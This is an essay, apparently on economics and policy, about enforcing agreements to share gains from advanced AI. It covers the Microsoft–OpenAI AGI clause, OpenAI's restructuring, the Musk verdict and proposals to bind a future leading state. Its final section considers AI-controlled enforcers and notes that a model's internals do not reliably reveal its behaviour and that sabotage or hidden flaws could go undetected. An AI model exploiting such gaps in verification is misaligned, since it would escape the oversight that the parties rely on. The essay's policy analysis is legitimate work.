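Under the early terms, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition so open to dispute that a judge would have struggled to apply it. OpenAI also stood to benefit from a declaration of AGI, which would free it from its obligations to Microsoft.

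OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the test firmer. Willison cites a report in The Information that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This tied the clause to the profit cap, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could earn enough to pay those investors in full. But the test still depended on a forecast of what the systems could earn.

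In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. They also agreed that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products after AGI, so less would depend on the panel's decision. Verification would still end the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 even without verification.

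On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). In April they agreed that OpenAI would make its payments until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. The April announcement does not mention the research methods, so the panel may still have to decide about those.

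Contract theory helps explain why this term was hard to keep. Fixed shares are easier to enforce than shares that depend on something a court cannot check. Over seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft tied the term first to a vague event, then to a sum of profits, then to a panel's verdict, and finally to a date and a limit on payments.

The last change could have suited both companies. Suppose OpenAI's payments up to 2030 would total 30 units if its revenue grew slowly and 90 if it grew fast, and that the two are equally likely. Fast growth would probably come with better AI, so suppose that in half of the fast-growth cases the panel would verify AGI early and the payments would stop at 30. Microsoft would then have a 25% chance of receiving 90 units and a 75% chance of receiving 30, an average of 45.

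If the companies drop the AGI clause and cap the payments at 60, Microsoft receives 60 half the time and 30 the other half, which is also 45 on average. Microsoft is now less likely to receive the low figure, and OpenAI can never owe more than 60, so both gain if they dislike risk. The actual cap could favour either side, and OpenAI's announcement did not give its size.

### Why Microsoft agreed

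Most of the changes reduced Microsoft's control over OpenAI, as would be expected if a partner with better alternatives had pressed for them. OpenAI had found other suppliers. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI arranged to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion. Microsoft was exposed to hold-up because it had paid early, when OpenAI had few other backers.

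Microsoft did not have to accept new terms, because its contract ran to 2030 and courts could enforce it, so OpenAI needed to offer something in return. In October 2025 Microsoft got a longer licence, rights to models built after AGI, and the $250 billion order. GeekWire described concessions on both sides, with Microsoft giving up its right of first refusal in exchange for that order. The agreement also included Microsoft's support for the reorganisation OpenAI wanted, into an ordinary for-profit company. Any pressure in October may have come from Microsoft as much as from OpenAI.

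Microsoft's own alternatives had improved too. Two days after the April deal, Microsoft (2026) told investors that its customers could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers, and that it was building more models itself. Foley quotes an analyst, Wes Miller, who saw the new terms as partly an acknowledgement that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. When both sides have better alternatives, they gain less from an exclusive arrangement, so it makes sense to loosen it.

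The same call also provided direct evidence that exclusivity had become wasteful. Microsoft said it expected demand for its computing power to exceed supply at least until the end of 2026, even though it planned to invest about $190 billion that year. An exclusive right to supply a customer is worth less to a company that cannot build fast enough to meet demand, and the customer loses a lot by waiting. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also said that technology from its partnerships was "free to us for a long time", so Microsoft could give up being the only licensee without losing the use of the models.

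Microsoft's shareholding makes the conflict milder still. Microsoft owns a quarter of OpenAI, so for every dollar less that OpenAI pays it, it gets back roughly 25 cents in the value of its shares. Microsoft would also lose a lot if OpenAI got into trouble. OpenAI's commitments made up 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion, and The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI revenue. The companies' own statements about flexibility and certainty are weaker evidence, because they would probably have said the same if one of them had given in.

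The Amazon deal explains the timing of the April changes better than either of these accounts does. In the February joint statement, Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host "stateless" APIs, which retain nothing between requests. Amazon planned to sell a service that helps AI agents keep track of their data from one step to the next. That service has to call OpenAI's models, so the limits of Microsoft's rights were easy to dispute. The joint statement said the contracts had "always contemplated" the Amazon partnership and promised that Azure would host any stateless calls that came from it.

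The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud might violate the Azure contract, and that this was the immediate trigger for new talks. The two chief executives, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated in person for several weeks. Foley adds that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. She thought the new terms seemed to approve what was already happening.

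A settlement of this kind can benefit both companies even when nobody knows who would win in court. Suppose the disputed right is worth 20 units to Microsoft and losing the case would cost OpenAI 20. Each has an even chance of winning, and a lawsuit would cost each of them 3. Microsoft then expects to gain 7 from suing and OpenAI expects to lose 13, so both are better off if OpenAI pays Microsoft an amount in between. Ending Microsoft's payments to OpenAI could have been part of what OpenAI gave up to settle.

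The dispute cannot explain the January and October 2025 revisions, since they came before the Amazon deal. The best explanation for the whole sequence is that both companies needed exclusivity less over time, and that they renegotiated it when OpenAI needed to deal with other suppliers. OpenAI could ask for changes because its alternatives had improved, but it had to make concessions in return because Microsoft had enforceable rights.

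### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI's promise to its nonprofit was closer to a full early sharing deal, because it covered what would happen if the company made more money than anyone needed. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above these caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

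On 28 October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its owners exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

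The two arrangements give the nonprofit very different amounts depending on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the caps for all investors totaled 100 units.

| Total profits | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 13 |
| 100 | 0 | 26 |
| 135 | 35 | 35 |
| 500 | 400 | 130 |
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 1,300 |

The nonprofit is better off with shares if OpenAI is a moderate success, but if OpenAI captures a large part of the gains from advanced AI, the nonprofit loses most of what the caps would have given it. The right to additional shares would make up some of that loss, but how much depends on terms OpenAI has not made public.

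Supporters of the change can plausibly argue that a company with capped returns would have raised less money and earned less. But in the last row, 26 per cent of the uncapped company's profits would match the 4,900 units only if it earned almost four times as much as the capped company.

All the parties with a vote accepted the change. Investors got rid of a limit on their returns, OpenAI could raise money more easily, and the nonprofit's board exchanged an uncertain claim for a valuable one. The public, for whom the nonprofit was supposed to hold any returns above the limit, took no part in the talks.

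In the United States, state attorneys general are responsible for protecting the public's interest in charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a plan under which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer control the company. After discussions with both offices, it decided in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she did not object, and California's, Rob Bonta, reached his own agreement with the company.

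The attorneys general obtained terms about control and safety but did not bring back the caps. The nonprofit would continue to choose the company's directors, who would have to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety and security. A safety committee could stop the release of a model, and the company would notify the attorneys general of major changes.

As earlier sections noted, two parties may make a deal with the outsider who is due to receive a penalty. The attorneys general show the value and limits of an outsider with a legal duty. They helped keep the nonprofit in control but accepted a new division of the profits. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits in 2025, and six months later it agreed a cap on its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI has every reason to enforce the newer cap, because it limits what OpenAI pays. Enforcement of the older cap depended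 on a nonprofit whose company wanted more money from the investors it limited.

### What the jury decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, asked a federal court to reverse the company's reorganisation. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also wanted the judge to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion in gains. He argued that OpenAI had accepted donations as a charity and then abandoned its charitable purpose.

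After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 in about two hours. Fortune (2026) reports that the nine jurors decided only that Musk had missed the three-year filing deadline, not whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with them and said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

Microsoft won on the same ground. The Daily Journal reports that Musk claimed Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had led OpenAI to remove the profit cap, although the capped structure formally lasted until the 2025 reorganisation. The judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because Musk's version of events placed his claims within the three-year limit.

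The verdict was a finding about a deadline, so it cannot support the claim by OpenAI's lawyer that Musk's account was false. It also leaves open whether a donor could ever have enforced the original promise.

The deadline for bringing a claim matters for any long agreement to share gains from AI, because the agreement can weaken through a series of small changes, each of which costs little while profits are far away. Someone who sues after the first change will struggle to prove any loss, but by the time the loss is obvious, the deadline may have passed. Parties could address this by agreeing that the period for bringing a claim starts only when a payment falls due.

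### The accords of 2026

Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 include many more of the leading developers. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, says it consists of four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop their models. He mentions no promise to share profits or technology, and the accord would not penalize a company for breaking one.

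The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, signed by six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to alerts about serious incidents, but without deadlines or common limits on risk. These promises also concern safety and information, and give a company that falls behind no claim on a leader's earnings.

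Gan's model suggests this omission is important. Three companies in the model compete for a commercial prize, and the one that arrives first is likely to get more of it. They race through the last stage of development, from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, in 18 months. It would take 69 months if they all moved at the speed that was best for them jointly.

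In the main version of the model, the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent if companies race and about 4 per cent if they keep to the common speed. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to about 54 per cent, because each company still gains as much by getting ahead. Removing the contest for the prize would eliminate over 90 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common speed.

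A binding agreement to divide the prize equally, no matter who arrives first, would remove the contest. A rule requiring every company to publish its discoveries immediately would also do so, because no company could get ahead. Gan finds that the publication rule would slow the companies to the common speed, since each would also bear all the danger its research adds.

The size of the effect depends on assumptions. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap. Companies also race because each bears only part of the harm it risks, and the contest looks less important if this other cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the riskier case and 44 per cent in the safer one. Even at 44 per cent, there is a large role for the kind of term that the White House Accord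 appears to lack.

### From companies to states

Microsoft and OpenAI never took each other to court, but the possibility of a lawsuit affected the terms they agreed to. OpenAI could not stop paying or move its API to Amazon without risking a claim for damages. The old terms stayed in force until Microsoft accepted new ones, so Microsoft could ask for something in return for accepting them. But two rival states would negotiate from what each could get by walking away, as A and B do without a court, so the weaker one might receive very little for giving up its rights.

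States would also find it hard to copy Microsoft's shareholding in OpenAI. When OpenAI becomes more valuable, Microsoft gains without waiting for OpenAI to pay it, and company law limits how far OpenAI's managers can favour other owners. A government could buy shares in a rival country's AI companies, but that country's government could seize them, as governments have done with foreign oil companies. States would also lack the public accounts that American law requires from Microsoft, which show outsiders that billions of dollars are still being paid.

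One company and its partners are a small sample, and most of the evidence comes from announcements and press reports because the full contracts are not public. The case also doesn't show what happens once a leader emerges, since OpenAI has strong rivals. The situations for which OpenAI created the AGI clause and the profit cap never arose. OpenAI and its investors replaced both terms as extraordinary profits were becoming easier to imagine, but before anyone had earned them. States might likewise reopen a sharing deal years before one of them took a decisive lead.

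The review by the attorneys general may be the hardest part to copy in a deal between governments. If two governments agreed to drop a promise to poorer countries, no official with a duty to protect those countries would have to approve the change. The poorer countries would need leverage of their own or a vote under the original deal.

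## Proposals for binding a future AI leader

Microsoft could enforce its deal with OpenAI in court and owned shares in the company. Rival states would have neither protection, so most proposals for binding a future leader are meant to change what it could gain by leaving the deal. In the example of A and B, A gets 50 units by honouring an even split and 90 by leaving, and B gets 5 if A leaves. Reducing A's payoff from leaving to below 50 would protect the split. A smaller reduction, or an increase in what B gets if A leaves, would only get B better terms when the two renegotiate.

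### Promises, sacrifices and giving up an option

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a policy they call restraint. This promise is narrower than one to split the gains evenly, because a leader could honor it and still keep most of the gains. It would protect B's independence but not its 50 units.

One way to make a promise credible is "tying hands", which means arranging to be penalized later for breaking it. A government might promise restraint in public, so that voters and other countries would punish it for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments punish a state through their later dealings with it, which a dominant state might not need. In Patell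 and Guest's model, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it, which is 40 units for A.

A state can also make a sacrifice in advance, known as a sunk cost. Suppose A destroys 10 units today to show good faith. Staying in the deal is then worth 40 to A and leaving is worth 80, so A still gains 40 by leaving. A sacrifice can reveal intentions when only a sincere party would make it. Here an insincere A would make it too, because it has even more to gain from keeping B calm until A is strong enough to dominate.

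Growth can also make a fixed penalty too small to deter leaving. A penalty of 45 units would keep A in the deal at first, but if AI made everything ten times larger, A would gain 400 by leaving.

Patell and Guest suggest guarding against a change in the government's aims by appointing officials with a record of restraint, renewing assurances through regular diplomacy, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. These steps would slow a change of policy, though a later government could undo them.

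The United States could instead try to remove its own option of attacking, perhaps by building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or that refuse to help attack another country. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". It would lower A's walk-away payoff regardless of what its government wanted. But developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and B would have to be sure that A had no secret systems. Harmless-looking research could still lead to new weapons, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor.

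Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that cannot fire until an enemy attacks. A weapon that switches itself off at a rival's border would be simpler, because it has to detect only its own location, not who started the war. B would still worry about the rest of A's arsenal.

Binding a future leader is hardest if B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Suppose B would lose 20 units by starting a preventive war and 100 if it waited and A then destroyed its independence. If B is certain that waiting would lead to that outcome, it will fight. Now suppose B sees a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that A would then gain it, and the same chance that A would then use it against B. B's expected loss from waiting is about 34 units, so it still fights. If A's assurances reduce the last probability to 40 per cent, the expected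 loss falls to just under 20 units and B does better to wait.

A can therefore prevent a war even if its assurances don't fully convince B. Patell and Guest add that if B expects A's advantage to be temporary, the assurances only need to last until B catches up. But uncertainty about who is ahead helps a sharing deal only until A knows it has the lead.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

In an escrow arrangement, A would deposit assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Like the bonds discussed earlier, this would reduce A's walk-away payoff, and it would increase B's if B received the forfeited assets. Patell and Guest see three problems with this approach.

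The first question is when to return the deposit. If A gets it back on a fixed date, A can wait until then and break the deal the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something A can go on using, such as AI chips in a country that A does not control. A could run its models on the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips if A broke the deal. Alternatively, the third party could hold the deposit for a set period after A reaches some AI milestone, which would give B time to catch up or negotiate.

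The second problem is that a deposit large enough to restrain a future leader may be politically impossible today. The deposit could grow with A's economy, or consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. In a discussion of wagers between individuals, Forethought notes that the value of money set aside today depends on how people acquire new wealth. If governments auction rights to resources in space, that money can buy a share of them. If they give the rights away, it may be tiny compared with the new fortunes.

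The third problem is that if A becomes strong enough to overpower B, it might also take back its deposit by force. The host could destroy the assets as soon as it saw an attack on B, so A would have to strike B and the host at the same time to recover them.

Patell and Guest's other idea, automatic degradation, removes the third party. If sensors detected a first strike by A, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of A's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. A sharing deal might use a missed payment as the trigger instead. As with a bond that the bank destroys, the penalty would have to take effect before A and B could agree to cancel it.

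The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly automatic penalty. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An override like this could let a powerful state escape the penalty, but without one, a false alarm could be disastrous. B might also fake the signal that triggers the penalty, and A might build new systems that the mechanism does not cover. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today.

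### Keeping the lead small

Forethought's first option is to prevent either party from gaining a large lead. A and B would agree to grow in proportion to each other, and each would retaliate as soon as the other began to pull ahead. If neither gained an advantage, each might get about 47.5 units by abandoning the deal, less than the 50 it gets by keeping it.

This requires each side to see what the other can do, to care enough about the future, and to be unable to win by breaking the agreement once. Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections, and one limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Rivals in AI might similarly preserve a way to disable each other's systems. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that the safest likely path to superintelligence is for the United States and China to advance slowly together,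 under a continuing threat of sabotage.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A side that expected to reach superintelligence before the other could strike would not be deterred. Forethought also worries that one side could build up the decisive technology in secret.

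Another option from Forethought is to renegotiate in stages. The first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with talks on the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage from a badly judged deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be.

But a fixed end date can restart the race. Suppose the deal is about to expire, and whichever side is ahead when it does will get 92.5 of the next 100 units. Each side has an even chance of being ahead, and either can spend 10 units on a burst of research. If only one side does, its chance rises to 70 per cent.

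| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 50, B 50 | A 33, B 57 |
| A races | A 57, B 33 | A 40, B 40 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 40 instead of 50. If they expect this from the start, they may begin racing well before the deal expires. A permanent even split would remove the reason to race if both sides believed it would last.

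Special hardware could help enforce limits on a lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that can prove to outsiders how the owner is using them, or block forbidden uses. Rivals could use such chips to cap the size of training runs. They could also require each chip to have a licence that the other side regularly renews, so that A and B could each switch off much of the other's computing power. If that reduced A's walk-away payoff from 90 to 30, A would have no reason to leave. Aarne and Petrie expect the weaker side to use its veto mainly as leverage to get the leader to slow down or share technology.

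Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees that preserve the balance of power from guarantees that protect only a rival's sovereignty. A leader would much prefer to guarantee only sovereignty, because it could then keep advancing. A follower that accepted such a guarantee might be far behind by the time AI produced some unforeseen weapon, and would then have little leverage. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the follower may press for a balance of power while it is still strong.

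The chips could also hold rules that no state can change alone, because the chips would accept an update only after all or most participants had signed it. A leader could not repeal these rules as it could repeal a law. It could start making unrestricted chips, but that would give the others time to react. This arrangement comes close to what a court provides, though it would not save a term that everyone wanted to drop.

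If A secretly tampered with its own chips to free them from the rules, B's chips would still be bound by them, and A could refuse to sign an update that released B's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that verified compliance without enforcing it would probably be more stable, since B could stop complying as soon as it detected a breach.

Inspectors would also need to guard the chip supply. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one chip in every thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 10 per cent for a batch of 100, and a thief might need to compromise only one chip to steal a powerful model.

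By one estimate, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing could be enough to keep two rivals in an agreement. This assumes that each values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and that breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking first is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125 times the existing balance, before allowing for catastrophe. A risk above about 11 per cent therefore makes breaking first worse than staying in the agreement. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning were worth four times the existing balance, the risk would have to be above 67 per cent.

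### Building AI together

Two powers could make it harder to leave a deal by depending on each other. Forethought suggests that they centralise functions they would otherwise duplicate, much as members of the European Union merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies. A power that left would then have to rebuild those functions. If this cut A's walk-away payoff to 45, A would stay for its 50. But leaving must hurt A immediately, since otherwise A could announce its departure and bargain before losing anything. A leader with very capable AI might also rebuild the functions quickly.

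One option is for the United States and China to merge their AI research. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its best model. But a bare promise to share would not be credible, because either country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one.

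One proposal is for the two countries to merge two of their most successful laboratories and fund the joint laboratory well enough to keep it ahead of every other developer. Each country would receive its own version of every model. They would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less of it could run 10,000 times fewer copies. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead, neither country could get a better model by leaving the deal. The arrangement would fail if one country secretly built a superior laboratory or seized most of the shared computers.

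*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project shared among several countries, because its leader would struggle to persuade its partners in secret. But sharing decisions and protecting secrets would be harder. Britain and Canada helped the United States build the atomic bomb in a joint project of this kind, and the United States denied both of them access to the bomb after the war.

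Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes safeguards against a repeat of this. The United States and eight other founding countries would build AGI together in a project modelled on Intelsat. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least six founders. The United States could therefore block these decisions but not make them alone.

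Half the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could seize them, so every founder would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, and no one could unlock it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Seizing the buildings would gain the government much less, as long as nobody had kept a complete copy. But if one founder could use the switches alone, it could pressure all the others by threatening a shutdown.

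The draft treaty would need replacing within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the United States no longer needed its partners' chips, money or territory by then, the deadline would let it renegotiate with more bargaining power.

### Owning part of the leader

A follower could buy its share of the gains in advance. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies build AGI and sell shares widely around the world, including to rival governments and their citizens. He mentions 20 per cent as a possible limit for any one country.

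Suppose that investors in A and B each buy 20 per cent of the other side's AI companies before anyone leads, and that all the gains pass through these companies. If A takes the lead and the sharing deal ends, A's payoff falls from 90 to 73, because it owes B 18 and receives 1. B's payoff rises from 5 to 22. If they then split the usual surplus of 5 equally, A gets 75.5 and B gets 24.5, about three times what B would get without the shares. With stakes of 50 per cent, they would share everything equally even if the deal ended.

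This works only if A lets foreign owners keep their shares. Bostrom sees a strong temptation to expropriate them, because a successful AGI company might be very profitable, matter greatly to national security and employ few voters. If A takes the shares, the payoffs go back to 90 and 5.

Several of his safeguards would make seizure less rewarding. The company could keep data centres and copies of its models abroad, beyond the reach of its home government. Its data centres could also be designed to stop working unless enough countries kept sending them coded messages. No country could shut them down alone, but two-thirds of the group could do so together, which reduces the danger of one small member obstructing the rest.

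Bostrom also expects wealthy and politically influential investors in the leading country to defend property rights, since an attack on foreign shareholders could threaten their own holdings. But investors in the leading company may protect dividends for all shareholders while opposing any additional payments to a rival state. The home government could also tax the company heavily or ban it from selling its best systems abroad. B would then receive some money but no access to the technology that made A powerful.

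The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, relies on a pledge instead of shares. An AI company would promise, while enormous profits still looked unlikely, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a certain fraction of world output. If a company pledged half of its profits above 50 units and then earned 90, it would owe 20 and keep 70. It would gain only 20 by breaking the pledge, compared with the 40 A gains by abandoning an even split, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

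Even so, enforcement could be difficult. Forethought points out that an escrow account cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, and that people in most common-law countries generally cannot sign away income from a contract nobody has made. Companies have more options, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft show that they can make binding promises about future revenue. But Microsoft paid for its rights and could sue to protect them, while someone who gave nothing for a pledge might have no right to enforce it.

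OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise, and it ended once everyone with a vote agreed to replace it. A pledge to share windfall profits would be safer if an independent body owned the right to the money and the beneficiaries had to approve any change. Even then, a company might move its profits out of reach, or its government might take over the company.

### Sharing discoveries instead of money

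A leader that has already emerged may still have reason to share if the follower can threaten to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a deal in which the follower stops its research. In return, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

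The follower gains new technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the decisive breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new technology. But in one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only at a single distance.

| Discoveries by which the follower trails | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The follower prefers to race |
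| 2 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 or more | The leader prefers to stop sharing |

A very close follower has too good a chance of winning to stop, and one that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to keep sharing with it. If losing the final race is only a quarter as bad, the leader will not share at any distance, because it has less to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant follower gives up, and if they are worth too much, no deal can prevent a race.

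Paying the follower in cash can fail where sharing discoveries works. If the leader, A, pays the follower, B, to stop its research, A keeps advancing and the gap grows. B's threat to rejoin the race weakens, so A pays less each year and may eventually pay nothing. B would then do better to restart its research just before the payments end. A can foresee this and would stop paying earlier, which gives B a reason to leave earlier still, and so on until the deal fails on the first day. A single large payment does not solve the problem, because B could take the money and keep racing.

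Cash payments are most likely to fail in this way when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is probably far off. Sharing discoveries keeps B close enough to make its threat credible. When discoveries come more slowly, cash payments may last long enough to keep B out of the race, and in some versions of the model only cash works.

The deal can survive some secrecy. B may have little reason to do hidden research if an accident would expose it, or if the decisive breakthrough is far away. If B cannot see A's discoveries, A can hand over one discovery on each of several fixed dates. But a run of bad luck may leave A with nothing new to hand over, and B could not tell this from cheating.

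Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The American and Soviet draft would have stopped the spread of weapons without offering much in return. Other countries objected, including several that were close to being able to build a bomb, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that such help may have made some countries more likely to seek weapons.

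In the model, A does not share the most valuable discovery, the breakthrough, and B bears the loss from coming second. The deal therefore protects B's share of the earlier gains but gives B no claim on the breakthrough. It also relies on the threat of a race that both sides would probably want to call off. Permanent withholding has the same weakness in Farrell and Maskin's theory.

### Can AI enforce the deal?

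Forethought's most ambitious options would have AI systems enforce the deal. Each country could build an AI that would punish a breach even when punishment no longer served any purpose, so the two sides could not negotiate the penalty away. A could also install a system able to damage A's own assets if A broke the deal, which would leave A worse off if it walked away. But B would have to verify that the system worked this way, and A would have to let B inspect it without revealing how to disable it.

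The two countries could instead build a joint military force controlled by AI systems that follow the agreement. If this force could always defeat either country, A would gain nothing by leaving. Rival great powers have never created such a force, partly because whoever captured it would become dominant. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI might be much harder to capture. The force would also have to grow as quickly as the leader.

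In the optimistic case, an AI enforcer would solve the commitment problem itself. The American states created a common authority over themselves when they formed a federation, but rival powers have lacked an enforcer that all of them could trust with enough weapons. An AI might follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. Leaders whose armies and economies already depended on AI might be willing to rely on it. They would only need to prefer it to war or to falling hopelessly behind, even if they did not trust it completely.

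But the same technology may also make the balance of power shift faster. In the earlier example from Powell's model, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points. Suppose an enforcer takes two years to build and B's chance of winning falls by half a point a month. B would lose 12 points before the enforcer was ready, so it would attack. If better AI halved the building time but doubled the speed of B's decline, B would still lose 12 points. AI would help only if it sped up the building of the enforcer more than it sped up B's decline.

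The two countries would also need to check the AI enforcer. Inspecting a model's internal settings does not reliably show how it will behave, and one country could sabotage a system that both helped to train. If they used another AI to check the enforcer, they would have to trust that AI too. Advanced AI might make these checks much better, and an agreement could tolerate some remaining doubt. But a small chance of a hidden flaw is more serious when the system controls enough force to defeat both countries.

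When the enforcer takes over also matters. If A and B build the enforcer while their prospects are equal, it could protect the even split. If they wait until A is ahead, A has no reason to accept those terms, and the enforcer might make a split of 92.5 to 7.5 permanent.
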